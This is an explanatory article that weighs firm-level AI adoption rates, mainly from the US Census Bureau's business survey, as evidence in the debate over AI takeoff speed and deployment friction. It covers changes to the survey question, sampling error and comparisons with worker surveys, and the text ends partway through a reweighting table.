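# Firm-level AI adoption rates as evidence about deployment friction

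## The forecasts that adoption rates are used to judge

An AI adoption rate is the share of a stated population (firms, workers or paying customers) that reports or shows any use of artificial intelligence in a stated period. Statistical agencies, central banks and private companies have published many such rates since late 2022, when generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, reached the general public. Economists use these rates to study productivity and jobs. People who forecast the course of AI also use them as evidence in an older argument about whether systems much less general than humans would spread through the economy or whether institutions would delay them.

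Deployment friction here means anything other than an AI system's own ability that delays its use where it would be profitable. It includes rules, approval procedures, old software, retraining and the reorganisation of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, gives some idea of how long the delay lasts. A medical system that matches doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training before it is widely used. Coding assistants took between one and four years from release to become widespread among software developers. Small and medium firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the technical staff, computing infrastructure or money to connect AI to their existing systems.

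This definition of friction is narrower than the everyday meaning of "slow adoption". It excludes cases where a firm doesn't use a tool because the tool makes too many mistakes, which is a shortfall in ability, or because the firm has no work for which the tool would be profitable, which isn't a delay.

### AGI, takeoff and the years before

AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people can do. There is no agreed test for it. Takeoff is the transition from AI that is useful for some tasks to AI that matches and then far exceeds people at nearly all of them. People have long disagreed about how fast that transition will be and what the world will look like during it.

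Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25 percent chance that this takes less than a year, 50 percent less than three years and 80 percent less than ten. He called these numbers unsettled. The words "could readily" make this a measure of ability. An AI might be able to do a fifth of all office work while offices had handed over almost none of it, and adoption rates are evidence about that gap.

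The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated this question in 2008, with Hanson arguing for gradual change. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains running on computers, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the leading gradualist was then Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend).

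### Christiano's case for early and growing effects

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) placed the main disagreement in the years before AGI. Both camps expected AGI to have enormous effects, but they disagreed about whether weaker systems would already have transformed the world by the time it arrived. The economic effect of weaker systems became a test of the two views because it can be observed before AGI arrives. The answer also matters to people who work on safety, since a plan made for a world that AI has already transformed may be useless in one that looks like 2018 until just before AGI.

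Christiano's argument has two steps. First, a somewhat worse version of any technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it earlier. Second, a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would have nearly as great an effect. If some system could eventually push growth to 100 percent a year, an earlier one should push it to something like 50 percent, and Christiano guessed that the two would be years apart, rather than months or decades. People called this position "slow takeoff", a poor name because the position implies that AI changes more of the world, and sooner. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying.

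Christiano stated the claim in terms of world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce. He expected a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), and doubling in eight requires about 9 percent. World output has grown by roughly 3 to 4 percent a year since 2010, a pace at which doubling takes around two decades. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that requirement, the criterion would be met automatically, because any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, provided the economy was not shrinking beforehand.

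Christiano also thought history strongly supported the pattern of crude versions preceding good ones, with nuclear weapons the largest exception. He considered the comparison of chimpanzees with humans the best argument against his view, since their brains differ only slightly but their abilities differ immensely. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness or for science, whereas engineers will make every generation of AI as useful as they can. He also argued that if a sum of money will buy a system that could take over the world, half that sum would have bought a less powerful but still world-changing system some months earlier, and an investor would have wanted the profit from those months.

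The gradualist forecast could be right about the technology and still be wrong about its economic effect. If AI improves smoothly but firms take years to install it, while a true AGI can put itself to work at once, the economic effect would jump even though ability did not. Christiano's brief reply was that today's AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and the systems that come in between will take an intermediate length of time. The second step of the main argument depends on this reply, the gradualist forecast's claim about lag, because a slightly worse AI has nearly the same effect only if people can get it into use.

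*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives one reason why a better system would be quicker to install, and attributes it to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. An advanced system might adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems, much as a capable new employee learns an unfamiliar filing system without waiting for the firm to replace it. Much of what firms now spend on installing AI goes on compensating for what the AI cannot do, and that part of the cost should fall as ability rises. But greater ability does not remove the need for legal permission, such as approval for a drug, and Yudkowsky built his reply on cases of that kind.

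### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay heading by heading in a written chat. Under "Deployment lag", he wrote that a large part of his own model of the delay was adoption lag, regulatory lag and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries".

Yudkowsky's recurring example was vaccine development. He argued that people can already design a vaccine in about a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour accomplishes very little. If the whole process takes two years, cutting the design step from one day to one hour shortens it by about 0.1 percent. He also argued that governments could raise output greatly by letting people build homes and cross borders freely, but mostly forbid it, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. Even flawless machine translation, which he thought might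 come years before AGI, would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because few of them are linguistic.

From these cases he generalized that the economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the bureaucracy. His example of the exception was Bitcoin, which escaped the regulators for long enough to become huge, whereas earlier digital money that was only somewhat better ran into the law. His friction forecast applied the same rule to AI. He expected world output to keep growing at its usual rate of around 5 percent a year until a system arrived that needed nobody's approval, and he expected human extinction at that point.

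Christiano thought this picture was too uniform. When asked where an AI boom could take place, he listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He granted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build, but thought it improbable that the entire world would. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world already rejects open borders, and that its regulators make the same mistakes more consistently than anyone could have arranged on purpose. Neither had systematic evidence at hand. Slow permission in a few sectors does not show that most of the economy works that way. Firms can change how they do much of their ordinary business, such as bookkeeping, marketing copy, customer support and internal software, without any agency's approval.

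Yudkowsky allowed for an exception. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would look to a relatively unregulated industry, and he named programming tools and artificial companions. Heavy use of AI among programmers alone therefore doesn't count against the friction forecast. Heavy use in hospitals, banks and construction would count against it, as would an effect on total output.

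Friction also does not imply the ending Yudkowsky forecast, which depends on a separate claim that general intelligence has a threshold, as a nuclear pile does. If each generation of neutrons produces 0.999 times as many in the next, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it runs out of control, and a smooth change in design can carry the pile from one state to the other. Slow adoption by companies is not evidence either way about whether AI has such a threshold. Friction does help Yudkowsky answer Christiano, who asked why enormously profitable products should not also appear out of nowhere if a system able to end the world can. Yudkowsky could accept powerful prototypes without powerful products because he thought bureaucracy and general sluggishness keep the prototypes from earning much.

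Timing also matters, though discussions of adoption data tend to overlook it. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose technology could both end the world and drive a car properly, but whose car would not be approved for sale until a few years after the world had ended. That scenario doesn't require unusual friction. If a system that could transform the economy appears T years before AGI, and firms need L years to put it to work, its effect shows up before AGI only if L is smaller than T. A forecaster who expects AGI very soon can therefore expect earlier systems to have little economic effect, even if firms adopt them at a normal pace. A small effect before AGI would match the friction forecast without showing that its explanation was right.

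Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model ruled out too little. It seemed to him to predict extraordinary events at the end and none before, which gave an observer nothing to check. The two later exchanged some dated and numerical predictions, though with difficulty. Others who expect a sudden takeoff have since objected that their belief concerns AGI and implies no forecast about lesser software, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast a radioactive substance decays. Christiano answered that anyone who calls takeoff sudden has already said that earlier systems will not transform the world, and must set some limit on their effects. He seems to have the better argument, because calling takeoff sudden compares it with the period before and is therefore partly a claim about that period. But that claim can be vague, in which case moderate success for AI is only weak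 evidence against it.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share much of Yudkowsky's opinion of institutions, but not his view of how AI development will end. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI's transformative economic and social effects will come slowly, over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In World Bank slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up what he expects for labour in a world with advanced AI as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

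Their mechanism is more detailed than Yudkowsky's. Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the route from laboratory to economy into four stages. Developers produce a capability, someone turns it into a product, individual users learn to work with the product, and then structural, organisational and legal changes follow, which often require many parties to act together. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a faster model eases only the first. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, wrote that a society cannot speed up the later stages by buying more chips from Nvidia.

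For the final stage, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. They also observe that the steps AI improves inside a firm are seldom the ones holding up the work, which parallels the vaccine argument. Earlier software has already sped up the steps that software can easily speed up, and the remaining bottlenecks persist because of regulation or some other outside constraint. In law and scientific research, they add, competitors who all gain the same tool may simply escalate against one another, with little benefit to society.

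They disagree, however, with Yudkowsky's expectation that AI above some capability threshold would bypass bureaucracy. They hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design, and they reject fast takeoff for that reason. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems build better systems in a repeating cycle.

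Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even while capabilities advance rapidly. They were therefore puzzled when readers warmed to their essay after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's model GPT-5 in 2025, and they said that a breakthrough the next day should not count against them either. Most evidence about AI progress thus does not bear on their view, but evidence about diffusion, meaning how far and how fast use spreads, could seriously undermine it. They take a firm position on diffusion, completely disagreeing with the claim that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed.

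### What each forecast implies for adoption

The table describes each position by the lag between when a system could do some work profitably and when firms routinely use it for that work.

| Forecast | Use of AI before AGI | The lag as systems improve | Arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradualist (Christiano) | Slow at first, then wide, with large economic effects years ahead of AGI | Shrinks by degrees | Continues a transformation already under way |
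| Friction (Yudkowsky) | Strongest in lightly regulated niches, with little effect on total output | Stays long until a system can bypass institutions | Abrupt break |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Spreads over decades, with large effects in the end | Stays long, because the limits lie outside the system | No jump |

Every forecast in the table allows for slow early uptake. Christiano said that the AI of his day was slow to deploy, so a low adoption rate in the first years of generative AI does little to refute him. The lack of a productivity boom is not decisive either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains. The absence of aggregate effects so far fits either slow integration or the start of a "J-curve", in which measured productivity stalls or dips while firms pay to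 reorganise, then climbs.

The gradualist forecast is set apart by its claim in the third column, which a rising adoption rate does not establish. If every new AI capability took five years to reach half of all firms, use of a capability released in 2023 would still climb through 2024, 2025 and 2026, even though the lag had not changed. Support for that claim would come from a later and better capability reaching half of firms faster, say in three years. The comparison should preferably cover the same industries, since a shift of attention from hospitals to software companies would also make the average delay look shorter. Even within the same industries, the later system may spread quickly because firms that already have an AI subscription receive the next model without going through procurement again.

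Adoption data are much less useful for distinguishing the friction forecast from the normal-technology view, because their predictions match on most of what a survey could detect before AGI and differ on what happens afterwards. Slow uptake is evidence for both, and rapid, consequential uptake in regulated industries would be evidence against both.

The word "consequential" makes depth of use relevant, meaning how much of a firm's work AI touches, as measured by functions, tasks, hours, changed procedures or money. Yudkowsky's forecast was about economic effect, so it could still hold if nearly every firm had a chatbot somewhere and little else had changed, whereas Christiano's forecast could not be consistent with that situation for long. Those who expect advanced systems to spread rapidly also think the right benchmark is deep integration into the economy, rather than sign-ups.

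Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of AI being widely adopted but not used in depth. Hundreds of millions of people had ChatGPT, but almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors reported using AI, a figure that includes the transcription of dictated notes, but about 12 percent in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. A survey question about any use of AI does not distinguish doctors who use it only to transcribe notes from those who use it to check a diagnosis.

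## Reading the Census Bureau's survey of businesses

Claims about how many American companies use AI often rely on the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Its headline AI figure is a firm-weighted rate, meaning that every firm counts equally, so a three-person bakery affects the figure as much as a national bank does. The published rate rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 25.0 percent in the autumn of 2026, but the Bureau changed the question twice in between, and the first change accounts for a large part of the rise.

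### How the Bureau collects the answers

The Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). The sample represents nearly all US businesses with employees. It excludes farms, railroads, religious organisations, private households, government, and self-employed people with no staff.

The Bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses each and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks. Each business therefore gets it every 12 weeks for a year, and then the Bureau replaces the entire sample. Two successive releases describe different businesses, and within a sample year only every sixth release covers the same panel.

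The survey is voluntary. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) estimates that the form takes nine minutes on average, but only about one business in ten fills it in, so a panel yields roughly 20,000 replies. The Bureau weights these replies to correct for the missing ones. If 1,000 firms with four or fewer employees in one state receive the form and 100 return it, each reply counts for ten firms. The Bureau makes this correction by state and size, then again by industry and size.

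Weighting does not correct every error. It uses three size classes (four or fewer employees, five to 19, and 20 or more), so a manufacturer with 5,000 employees is in the same class as a restaurant with 25. If very large firms answer less often than mid-sized ones, the weights do not correct for it. They also do not help if firms that are keen on AI are more or less willing than others to answer questions about business trends. The Bureau has no direct measure of such errors, and nobody knows whether they raise or lower the AI rate.

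The Bureau also drew the sample it used until July 2026 from its 2023 register. It removed firms that had since closed, but the sample included no firms founded in 2024 or 2025. New firms have no old systems to work around and probably use AI more than others do. If so, the survey's rate is slightly too low.

Sampling error, the chance variation in which firms are sampled, is easier to estimate. For a simple random sample of 20,000 replies and a true rate of 25 percent, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, and the 90 percent margin is about half a point either way. The real margin will be somewhat wider because the replies carry unequal weights. A change of a few tenths of a point between releases is therefore not, by itself, evidence that adoption has changed.

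### What counts as a yes

In November 2025, the Census Bureau introduced a form for its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) that names a two-week period and includes the question "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" Respondents can answer yes, no or do not know, and they answer for the whole domestic company, including its subsidiaries. One employee using a chatbot once is enough for a yes, provided that the respondent has heard about it, and in a large company the respondent may well not have. A firm that last used AI three weeks ago should answer no.

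A footnote on the form defines AI as computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, with examples including predictive analytics, voice recognition, image processing and data analytics. Much of this technology is older than ChatGPT, and a lender with a ten-year-old fraud filter can truthfully answer yes, so the BTOS rate covers more than generative AI. The Bureau added the definition on 23 October 2023, several weeks after it began asking about AI, so the first respondents had to decide for themselves what the term covered.

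The Bureau calculates the adoption rate by dividing the yes answers by all answers, including "do not know", which makes up around a tenth of them. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a healthcare data consultancy's compilation of Census figures, reports that 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses answered yes and 63.0 percent no in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. That leaves 9.4 percent who did not know. Excluding them would raise the rate to 30.5 percent. If all of them did use AI, the true rate would be 37.0 percent.

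### The break of November 2025

From September 2023 until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the first result as 3.7 percent and the last as about 10 percent. *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (Conversable Economist 2025) puts the rate at about 5 percent at the start of 2024.

The Bureau released the last of these figures on 20 November 2025, but the replies came from a round that ended in early October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. Three rounds never took place. When the survey resumed on 17 November, the Bureau had replaced "producing goods or services" in its question with "any of its business functions", and the rate was 17.3 percent.

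Under the old wording, the rate rose about five points in some 20 months, or a quarter of a point a month. Growth at that pace would explain perhaps half a point of the jump from about 10 to 17.3 percent. The rest is firms that were already using AI but could not report it under the old wording. Joining the two series makes AI use appear to have multiplied more than sixfold between September 2023 and October 2026, but it somewhat less than tripled under the first wording and rose by about two fifths under the second. The Federal Reserve (2026) flagged the rewording beneath its chart of the series, and Poleg's *Firms using AI* rightly leaves a visible gap at that point.

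The old and new questions measure different things. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that the old wording covered the use of AI to produce goods or services, as opposed to simple tasks such as drafting emails. An architect's office that used a chatbot only for its correspondence should have answered no in September 2025 and yes in December. The old wording came closer to measuring production use, meaning routine use in making or delivering what a firm sells, although a single trial during the two weeks also counted. Production use is more informative about the economic effects that the forecasts concern, and the regular series for it was at about 10 percent when it ended.

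### Why the rate sometimes falls between releases

The next table shows the national rates that Kent Applied compiled for the new wording, arranged by panel. Each row follows one panel through three rounds of questions, 12 weeks apart. The letters are only labels.

| Panel | Periods ending 16 Nov 2025 to 25 Jan 2026 | Periods ending 8 Feb to 19 Apr 2026 | Periods ending 3 May to 12 Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
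| A | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| B | 17.2% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| C | 17.8% | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| D | 17.7% | 19.1% | 20.6% |
| E | 18.2% | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| F | 18.9% | 19.8% | 21.5% |
| Average | 17.9% | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The rate dropped from 18.9 to 17.5 percent in early February 2026, in the order of publication, which runs down each column and then to the top of the next. The two figures came from different businesses, so the drop doesn't show a retreat from AI, though a reader of the headlines could have taken it for one. Panel A's rate had risen slightly when it was asked again after 12 weeks, and every panel's rate rose in every round.

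Panel A seems to have fewer AI users than the other panels, or fewer who reply. In health care, it had the lowest rate of the six panels in all three rounds, by about two points or more each time. Such chance differences last until the sample is replaced, so it is best to compare each release with the one 12 weeks earlier, or the average of six releases with the average of the previous six.

The Bureau introduced a new sample at the end of July 2026. Its six successive panels gave 21.8, 22.4, 23.2, 23.8, 23.8 and 24.6 percent, an average of 23.3. That is 2.5 points above the previous average, a larger change than either of the two before it. Adoption may have sped up, but some of the increase could also come from surveying different businesses, particularly if the new sample added younger firms.

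### The "Super Intelligence" wording

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. In ordinary usage, though, superintelligence means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, so an accountant who used AI to reconcile invoices would not report using superintelligence.

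The Bureau began using the new term in the BTOS with the collection that started on 19 October 2026. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the text in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, a post on his software blog. Businesses now report whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function. The parenthetical should prevent most misunderstandings, and businesses in the panels that first received the new term had seen the old one 12 weeks earlier.

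The Bureau changed the examples at the same time. The old list consisted of technical terms such as machine learning and natural language processing. The new one describes uses, such as generative SI for marketing, product design or coding, and SI-powered forecasting or pricing. A respondent who had never thought of the firm's marketing copy as "natural language processing" might recognise it in the new list. The unfamiliar name could therefore lower the reported rate while the more recognisable examples raise it, so a steady rate would not prove that respondents ignored both changes.

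The new wording has had no visible effect on the national rate so far. The first two releases to use it gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent, after 24.6 percent in the last release under the old wording. These are rises of 2.4 and 2.6 points from the same panels 12 weeks earlier. The previous six releases showed 12-week rises of between 1.8 and 3.2 points, although those comparisons spanned the change of sample. With only two releases, an effect of about half a point in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

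In health care the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent when the wording changed, but the rate in the panel behind the lower figure had risen from 23.5 percent in July. The 27.6 percent was also well above any rate previously recorded for the sector.

### The chart that showed large firms retreating

In September 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used BTOS data to chart AI use by firm size. He concluded in *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* that adoption was slowing at large companies. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* reported that the rate for firms with more than 250 employees had peaked just below 14 percent and dropped to 12 percent over the summer. The article called the decline small and perhaps temporary, but also connected it with frustration over poor returns.

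Other outlets were less careful. Holmes, in *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing*, wrote that AI use had fallen across American businesses, but the national rate had risen from 9.2 percent in the second quarter to about 10 percent by the autumn. Fortune (2025) presented the 9.2 percent rate, and the 3.7 percent rate from September 2023, as rates for large firms, when both are rates for all firms. The rate for large firms was several percentage points higher by the middle of 2025.

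The apparent decline among large firms may be sampling error. Only about one US employer in a hundred has 250 or more employees, and the Bureau does not sample large firms more heavily than small ones. If 200 of the 20,000 replies to a survey come from such firms, a rate of 13 percent has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points. Slok's line was an average of six surveys, which reduces the error to about one point, and the change in that average over three or four surveys has an error of about the same size. A fall of nearly two points is therefore about two standard errors. That would be respectable evidence if somebody had predicted the fall, but the chart had seven lines, and the fall was measured on one of them from its highest point.

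Averaging also hides how a fall comes about. Each new survey replaces the one from 12 weeks earlier, so the average moves by a sixth of the difference between the two. For it to drop by nearly two points, the new surveys' combined total had to be nearly 12 points lower than that of the surveys they replaced. Normally, the same panels of firms would have answered both. But the Bureau began collecting from a new sample on 14 July 2025, the month the average peaked. From then on, the surveys entering the average came from a different set of large firms than the surveys leaving it.

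Nobody seems to have shown that the new sample caused the dip, and the next change of sample, in July 2026, had no obvious effect on the national rate. But a new sample could easily shift the rate for a group of perhaps 200 firms, and that is a simpler explanation than large companies suddenly losing interest during a summer when the national rate kept rising.

The survey kept the old wording for only a few more weeks, too short a time to settle the matter. Willison redrew the chart in November 2026, again with six-survey averages. Under the new wording, AI use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent by October. This doesn't refute Slok, because large firms could have cut back on AI in production while adopting it in marketing and personnel departments, and the regular question no longer separates the two. But the retreat that many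 read into the earlier chart did not follow, and the dip was always weak evidence of deployment friction.

### Firm size and industry

Willison's averages for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, calculated from the Bureau's file, show how AI use varies with the number of employees.

| Employees | Firms using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
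| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, the adoption rate barely varies with size, though the very smallest firms are slightly ahead of those with five to 19. In a two-person firm, the owner's own chatbot subscription counts as the firm's use of AI, and the owner also fills in the form. Above 50 employees, the rate rises steeply with size. Larger firms have more departments where somebody might use AI, so part of the rise would appear even if employees at all firms were equally inclined to use it.

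The national average for those same six surveys was also 23.3 percent, matching the rate for firms with one to four employees. Such firms make up more than half of all employers, so the headline BTOS rate largely reflects very small businesses and can stay low even while most big employers take up AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the rate for the winter of 2025–26 at 18 percent of firms, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

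The Census article on firm size also found that AI use rose among firms with 20 or more employees between December 2025 and May 2026, with no statistically significant change among smaller firms. The national rate accelerated further after that, which would have been very unlikely without growth among small firms.

AI adoption varies more by industry than by firm size. According to the same article, the national rate was 19.8 percent in the collection round that ended on 3 May 2026, but the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks sectors nationally using a special set of AI questions that the Bureau added that winter. Information, finance, professional services and education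 are at the top. Agriculture, transportation and construction are at the bottom, and manufacturing is in the lower half.

Yudkowsky had named programming tools as a likely exception to his friction forecast, so the information sector's lead is weak evidence against it. Finance is stronger evidence, because it is heavily regulated and its adoption rate is well above average. Health care and social assistance has also stayed above the national rate, although its lead shrank from 2.9 points in the winter to 1.8 points by the autumn of 2026. The ranking of sectors tracks how much desk work they do more closely than how heavily they are regulated. Regulation hasn't kept AI out of banks and clinics, but it may still have kept AI away from lending decisions and diagnoses, since the survey counts a bank as an AI user even if it uses a chatbot only for its newsletters.

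Sector averages can mislead too. Within health care, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, and the sector's figures also include child care centres. The Bureau also excludes companies that operate in more than one sector from all the sector rates. For example, a retailer with its own trucking division counts toward the national rate but not toward the retail or transportation rates. Such companies tend to be large, so the sector rates probably understate AI use at the big firms in each industry.

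### A checklist for any BTOS figure

1. **Find the wording.** Figures collected up to early October 2025 are about "producing goods or services", those collected from 17 November 2025 about "any of its business functions", and those collected from 19 October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI".
2. **Check what the date stands for.** The Census article dates the national rate of 19.8 percent to 3 May 2026, when collection ended, whereas Kent Applied dates the same figure to 19 April, the last day that respondents reported on. Publication comes later still.
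3. **Compare like with like.** Use the release 12 weeks earlier, or averages of six, and see whether a new sample came in between. The last two began in July 2025 and July 2026.
4. **Identify the population.** A rate for all firms, for large firms and for firms weighted by employment can differ by a factor of two in the same month.
5. **Look up the standard error, above all for a size group, state or industry.** The Bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error exceeds half of the estimate, which is a loose limit. A published 10 percent may still have an error of almost five points.
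6. **Do not treat everyone else as a non-user.** About a tenth of respondents do not know.
7. **Make sure that the figure is about actual use.** The Bureau also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months, and that rate is usually a few points higher.
8. **Watch for the next revision.** In September 2026 the Bureau invited comments on further changes to the survey's treatment of AI, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). Another break in the series may follow.

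## Reconciling business surveys with worker surveys and payment records

In late 2025, three well-run American surveys put AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares them. The choice of figure matters for the argument about deployment friction, because 18 percent would mean that most firms had not started using AI three years after ChatGPT came out, while 78 percent would mean that few large employers had yet to start.

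The three figures are shares of different things, so they don't directly contradict one another. But the usual explanation, that large firms adopt AI at higher rates and employ more people, accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between the lowest and highest figures.

### Who answers, and about what

The 18 percent comes from the BTOS, in which one person answers for the whole company and every firm counts once.

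The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a national online survey of individuals. The survey began in 2020 and added questions on generative AI in August 2024, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Between 5,000 and 6,000 people typically answer those questions each quarter. The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The definition covers tools such as ChatGPT that create text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, so a bank clerk whose transactions pass through a machine-learning fraud filter should answer no. The question does not mention the employer, so a paralegal who drafts letters with a private ChatGPT account should answer yes. It also sets no time period.

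The 78 percent comes from the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which included questions about AI in November 2025. The 1,032 executives who replied chose from seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning, and text generation with large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). A firm counted as an adopter if its executive chose at least one. The published rate is weighted by employment, so it means that 78 percent of employees work for a firm that uses at least one of these technologies, whether or not they use it themselves. For LLMs alone, the figure is 54 percent.

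| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | What counts once | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Someone replying for the firm | Any AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Each firm | 18% |
| RPS | The worker | Generative AI for the worker's own job | Each worker | 41% |
| SBU | A senior executive | Any of seven listed technologies | Each employee of the firm | 78% |
| SBU | A senior executive | Text generation with LLMs | Each employee of the firm | 54% |

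### What workers report

The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, according to the survey team's summary for the research organisation Equitable Growth (2026). Over the same period, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose rose from 45 to 62 percent.

The lack of a set time period in the worker survey question makes little difference. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used generative AI at work, and 35.2 percent had done so in the previous week. A time limit like the one in the BTOS would therefore have lowered the worker figure by perhaps five points.

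Gallup's panel of employees gives a similar level. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis 2026) followed more than 30,000 employees in the panel from 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Frequent users grew from under 10 percent to over 27 percent, and occasional users from 10 to 21 percent. Together they made up about 48 percent in early 2026, slightly above the RPS figures on either side of that date. The two surveys differ in sample and wording, so agreement within a few points is reassuring. The business surveys do not come close to that agreement. Gallup and the RPS do disagree about recent growth. Makridis attributes it mainly to occasional users becoming frequent ones, with few new users, whereas the total share of users in the RPS has risen by 12 percentage points since August 2024.

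The worker and business surveys agree much more on which industries lead in AI use than on how widely AI is used. The next table uses Allen's figures for the end of 2025. The manufacturing row is calculated from the changes Allen reports for that sector.

| Industry | Firms using AI (BTOS) | Workers using generative AI (RPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
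| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | about 40% |
| Accommodation and food | 8% | 21% |

The industries fall in the same order in both columns, apart from a near tie between finance and professional services, so both surveys seem to track real differences between industries. The worker rate is higher in every industry, so differences in industry mix cannot explain the overall gap. The relative gap is widest in wholesale trade and manufacturing, where the worker rate is more than three times the firm rate. A distributor whose buyers and clerks write emails with a chatbot may not consider itself an AI user.

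### Reweighting the Census figures by employment

Allen thinks the gap comes mainly from the mix of firms behind each figure. Firms with 250 or more employees report the most AI use, and they make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56.2 percent of those firms' workers. According to the news site TechInformed, this helps reconcile the 18 percent and 78 percent figures. The explanation is easy to test by weighting the Census Bureau's rate for each size class by that class's share of employment.

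The calculation below uses Allen's shares and Willison's BTOS averages for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. Allen gives one share for all firms with fewer than 50 employees, so the first rate is the unweighted average of the four smallest BTOS size classes. The rates for those classes barely differ, so a finer breakdown would hardly change the result.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI | Employment share × rate |
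|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 6.0 |
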